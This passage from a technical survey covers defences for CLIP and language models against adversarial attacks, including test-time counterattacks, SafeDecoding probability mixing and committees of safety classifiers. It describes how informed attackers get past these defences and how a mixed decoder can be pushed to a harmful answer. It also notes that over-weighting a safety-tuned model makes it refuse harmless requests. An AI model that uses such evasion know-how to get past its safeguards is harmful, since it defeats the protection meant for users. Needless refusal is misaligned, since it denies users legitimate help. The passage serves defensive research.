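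A single AdvXL encoder that had skipped the final fine-tuning on ImageNet scored 120.3 on captioning clean images, compared with 121.3 for CLIP in the same test, and 102.3 under attack at 4/255, compared with 12.9 for CLIP. A second encoder could therefore add little. Adversarially training the rest of LLaVA around the original CLIP did not work. LLaVA's average caption score without an attack fell from 100.3 to 54.8, and it still scored zero under the strongest attack.

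### Correcting pictures for CLIP

Other defences change how CLIP processes each image without retraining it. Most run one model several times instead of combining different models.

Some average over altered views of the picture. Random noise can disrupt an attack that depends on exact pixel values, so the average embedding of several noisy copies may be closer to the clean one. Malik, Aremu and colleagues (2026), in *ReACT-CLIP*, describe a general version:

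new embedding = f(x) + α · [ average of f over noisy copies − f(x) ]

Here f is CLIP's image encoder, and α sets how far to move the embedding. At α = 1 the result is the average over the noisy copies, and a larger α moves the embedding past that average. If one number in the embedding is 0.2 for the attacked picture and averages 0.5 over the noisy copies, α = 1.2 gives 0.56. Two earlier methods, AOM and Defend-CLIP, use this α with a fixed noise level.

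ReACT-CLIP adjusts the noise level to each picture. It adds weak noise and then stronger noise, and measures how far the embedding moves after each. The embeddings of attacked pictures tend to be unusually stable under weak noise but move a long way under stronger noise, so the method applies a stronger correction when the relative increase is large. To protect clean pictures, it adds this increase to a measure of how much slight changes to the picture alter CLIP's class probabilities, and corrects the picture only if the sum exceeds a threshold.

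Test-time counterattack (TTC), published in 2025, looks for a small change that moves the embedding as far as possible from its current position:

max over δ of ‖ f(x + δ) − f(x) ‖

TTC's counterattack changes the picture to move its embedding away from where it started, like an attack that doesn't use a label. If an attacker has already pushed the embedding into the wrong region, this may bring it back towards the right one. The same change could damage a clean picture, so TTC first adds a little random noise and counterattacks only if the embedding moves suspiciously little.

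Jiang and colleagues' successor, DOC, explores more varied directions. Another successor, MAC, comes from Kim and Um (2026), in *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder*. It works as follows:

1. Make a second view of the picture with a slight rotation, shift or change of scale, and sometimes blur, noise or a colour change.
2. Counterattack both views, using four steps and a limit of 8/255.
3. Apply another random alteration to each view, and measure how far its embedding moves. The further it moves, the more of the counterattack MAC keeps.
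4. Average the two views' similarity to each class phrase, and pick the highest.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) take a different approach in *Backdoor as Probe*. They calculate a change to one layer of CLIP that makes it produce a strong signal for attacked pictures and a weak one for clean pictures. Their method, BaP, needs no further training, but it does change CLIP's weights. When the signal exceeds a threshold, BaP moves the embedding away from its current position for two steps, then takes one step towards typical clean activations.

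### Results against an uninformed attacker

Malik and colleagues compared many of these methods with adversarially fine-tuned versions of CLIP on 12 datasets, using ten-step PGD. PMG-AFT is a fine-tuning method like TeCoA, but it also draws on the original CLIP's knowledge.

| Method | Clean accuracy | Attack at 1/255 | Attack at 4/255 | Attack at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 66.5% | 3.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
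| TeCoA | 43.2% | 26.4% | 4.7% | 0.1% |
| PMG-AFT | 45.7% | 30.7% | 5.6% | 0.1% |
| FARE | 54.4% | 22.8% | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| TTC | 62.6% | 32.4% | 23.3% | 5.5% |
| DOC | 62.9% | 43.7% | 32.4% | 2.1% |
| AOM | 50.6% | 55.9% | 49.6% | 13.3% |
| Defend-CLIP | 62.7% | 47.4% | 46.9% | 10.6% |
| MAC | 66.1% | 23.7% | 33.3% | 8.8% |
| ReACT-CLIP | 65.4% | 58.5% | 61.0% | 59.8% |

The training-free methods seem to do better on both clean and attacked images, but Malik and colleagues state that the attacks on them targeted the unchanged CLIP model, so the attacker did not know about the defence. They add that the papers on TTC, DOC, MAC, AOM and Defend-CLIP used the same setting.

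The scores show that the attacks were not aimed at the defences. AOM classified more pictures correctly after the 1/255 attack than before it, so an attacker who knew about AOM could have caused more errors by leaving the pictures unchanged. MAC and ReACT-CLIP also scored higher at 4/255 than at 1/255, although the larger budget allows every change that the smaller one does.

The fine-tuned models were almost certainly given a harder test than the training-free methods. In the LLaVA experiments, the caption score with FARE was 117.4 under attacks made on CLIP at 4/255, almost the same as without an attack. FARE's 0.9% in the table must therefore come from attacks made on FARE itself. If FARE had been tested only with attacks made on the original CLIP, it might have kept most of its 54.4% clean accuracy, and the advantage of the training-free methods would have been much smaller.

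Fu and Zhang do not specify whether the attacker knew about the training-free methods in their comparison at 1/255, described earlier. COLA, which maps a picture's embedding towards the space of the class phrases, had the best average results, with 62.0% clean and 46.2% robust accuracy. TTC had 58.6% and 38.7%, and AOM had 56.7% and 34.7%. PMG-AFT had 36.0% and 23.2%.

An uninformed attacker is sometimes realistic, since someone might attack the public CLIP model without knowing that a company has added a private defence. But tests against such an attacker measure resistance to transferred attacks, so their scores are not comparable with white-box robust accuracy.

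### Results against an informed attacker

Two of the papers include tests in which the attacker knew at least part of the defence.

| Defence | Test | Uninformed attacker | Informed attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAC | Ten datasets, 4/255 | 45.2% | 17.5% |
| BaP | ImageNet, 1/255 | 39.6% | 27.2% |

To attack MAC, Kim and Um ran the whole defence at every step but computed the gradient as if the defence left the image unchanged. This gradient is approximate because MAC is designed to move the image's embedding as far as possible. Similar approximations led to overestimates of the robustness of diffusion purifiers, so a better attack might reduce MAC's accuracy below 17.5%. Against TTC, the attack designed for MAC reduced accuracy to 2.4%.

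MAC may still be a reasonable choice. If the 17.5% figure for the informed attacker is correct, MAC is about as robust as TeCoA and PMG-AFT, for which Kim and Um list 13.0% and 15.1% accuracy at 4/255 on five other datasets. Both were trained for perturbations of that size, and they lost 16 to 19 points of clean accuracy on those datasets, while MAC loses almost none.

The test of BaP is weaker because the informed attack left out a part of the defence that provides much of its robustness. The attack was optimised to fool the edited model while keeping the detection signal low, but it did not account for the repair that follows detection. In another experiment, on 16 datasets, removing the repair's two steps away from the current embedding cut BaP's robust accuracy from 52.3% to 22.3%.

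Adding random noise to LLaVA's input images gave similar results. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* found that noise greatly improved the CLIP-based model's scores, even when the attacker knew about the noise and averaged over many noisy versions. The researchers warn that the gains do not hold against a fully informed attacker and recommend noise only as a black-box defence.

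BaP only slightly improved LLaVA's captions under attack. Wang and colleagues tested it on 100 photographs, using two attacks designed for large vision-language models with a budget of 16/255. BaP raised the caption score from 21.1 to 24.6 under one attack and from 19.1 to 23.6 under the other, on a scale where the score without an attack is 100.

Most of these defences take little extra computation. MAC needs 0.14 seconds per picture, compared with 0.06 for CLIP alone. BaP adds about a tenth to CLIP's time when it finds nothing suspicious, but takes 17 times as long as CLIP alone when it flags a picture.

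### Mixing next-token probabilities

A language model writes by repeatedly assigning a probability to every possible next token and choosing one. Two models with the same vocabulary can therefore share the work much as two classifiers do. SafeDecoding, a method from 2024, combines a model with a copy fine-tuned to refuse harmful requests:

mixed probability = p(token) + α · [ p_safe(token) − p(token) ]

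Here p comes from the original model and p_safe from the safety-tuned copy. SafeDecoding considers only tokens that both models rank highly, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. With α between 0 and 1, the formula is the same weighted average as in a mixed classifier. A larger α goes beyond the safety-tuned model, as in this invented example of the probability that an answer begins with a refusal:

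| Request | Original model | Safety-tuned model | Mix, α = 0.5 | Mix, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| Harmless | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.18 |

With α = 2, the mix refuses the harmful request more often than either model alone, but it also refuses more harmless requests, because it amplifies the safety-tuned copy's excess caution along with its useful refusals.

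Running both models for the whole answer would roughly double the computation. SafeDecoding combines them only for the first few tokens, because an answer that begins with a refusal usually continues as one. If it combines them for five tokens of a 200-token answer, the second model adds only 2.5% more generation steps, plus the work of reading the request, but the remaining 195 tokens have no extra protection.

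An attacker who knows about the mix needs text that works on the combined output. Fooling only the original model is not enough, and when α is above 1, lowering the original model's chance of refusing raises the mix's chance of refusing. The attacker therefore has to fool the safety-tuned copy, which probably shares many of the original's weaknesses because it started from the same weights.

### Why the margin guarantee does not carry over

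The margin lemma covers every change within a fixed budget. Text has no natural equivalent of 8/255, because replacing one word can reverse a sentence's meaning while rewriting the whole sentence may preserve it. A defender can limit how many tokens an attacker adds, as Howe and colleagues did in their experiments, but real users can write anything. An attached picture has a pixel budget, but the attacker can also change the text.

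Text also lacks a single correct answer, so the probability of refusing can be split among several wordings. Suppose a safety-tuned model gives three ways of starting a refusal probabilities of 0.30, 0.30 and 0.20, and a harmful start 0.20. It would refuse 80% of the time. An attack makes the original model give the harmful start a probability of 1, and the defender mixes the two models with a weight of α = 0.8 on the safety-tuned one. The harmful start then gets 0.36 and the most likely refusal only 0.24, so a system that picks the top token gives the harmful answer.

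Many systems choose tokens at random, which lets an attacker keep trying until an attempt succeeds, as with random choice among image classifiers. A language model that samples would choose a wrong token with a probability of 0.2 one time in five, whereas a classifier would not output a wrong class with that probability if another class had a higher one.

Errors can also build up over a long answer. If each token independently had a 1% chance of starting harmful text, a 200-token answer would have only a 13% chance of containing none. In practice, each token depends on the earlier ones. A model may recover from a bad start, but one bad choice can also make the next more likely. A guarantee for each token would therefore provide little assurance about the whole answer.

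### Committees of safety classifiers

Another option is to leave the language model unchanged and have several classifiers check the request or the answer. They make a single yes-or-no decision, so some of the reasoning about image classifiers applies here too. A classifier that reads the answer can also catch errors that build up over many tokens.

Suppose each of three classifiers misses 10% of harmful texts and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. If their errors were independent, the choice of rule would give these error rates:

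| Block the text when | Harmful texts missed | Harmless texts blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Any classifier flags it | 0.1% | 3.0% |
| At least two flag it | 2.8% | 0.03% |
| All three flag it | 27.1% | 0.0001% |

If the classifiers all made the same errors, every rule would miss 10% and wrongly block 1%. Real committees should fall between this case and fully independent errors, and an attacker will look for texts on which the classifiers fail together. The detectors that He and colleagues attacked, described earlier, show that little independence may remain.

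A committee of classifiers that blocks a text when any member flags it is guaranteed to catch at least as many harmful texts as its most robust member, whatever the attack, because a harmful text has to get past every member. With joined image encoders, by contrast, the weakest encoder limited the robustness of the whole. The drawback of the committee is that ordinary users have harmless texts blocked whenever any member raises a false alarm.

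The rule also affects how much computation the system uses. The system accepts a harmless text only after all the classifiers pass it, so the most common case takes the most computation. Another design uses less by sending a text to a large classifier only if a small one flags it. If the small classifier takes one unit of computation per text, and the large one takes ten but runs on only 5% of the texts, the average is 1.5 units per text instead of 11. But this design blocks a text only when both classifiers flag it, so the large classifier never checks an attack that gets past the small one.
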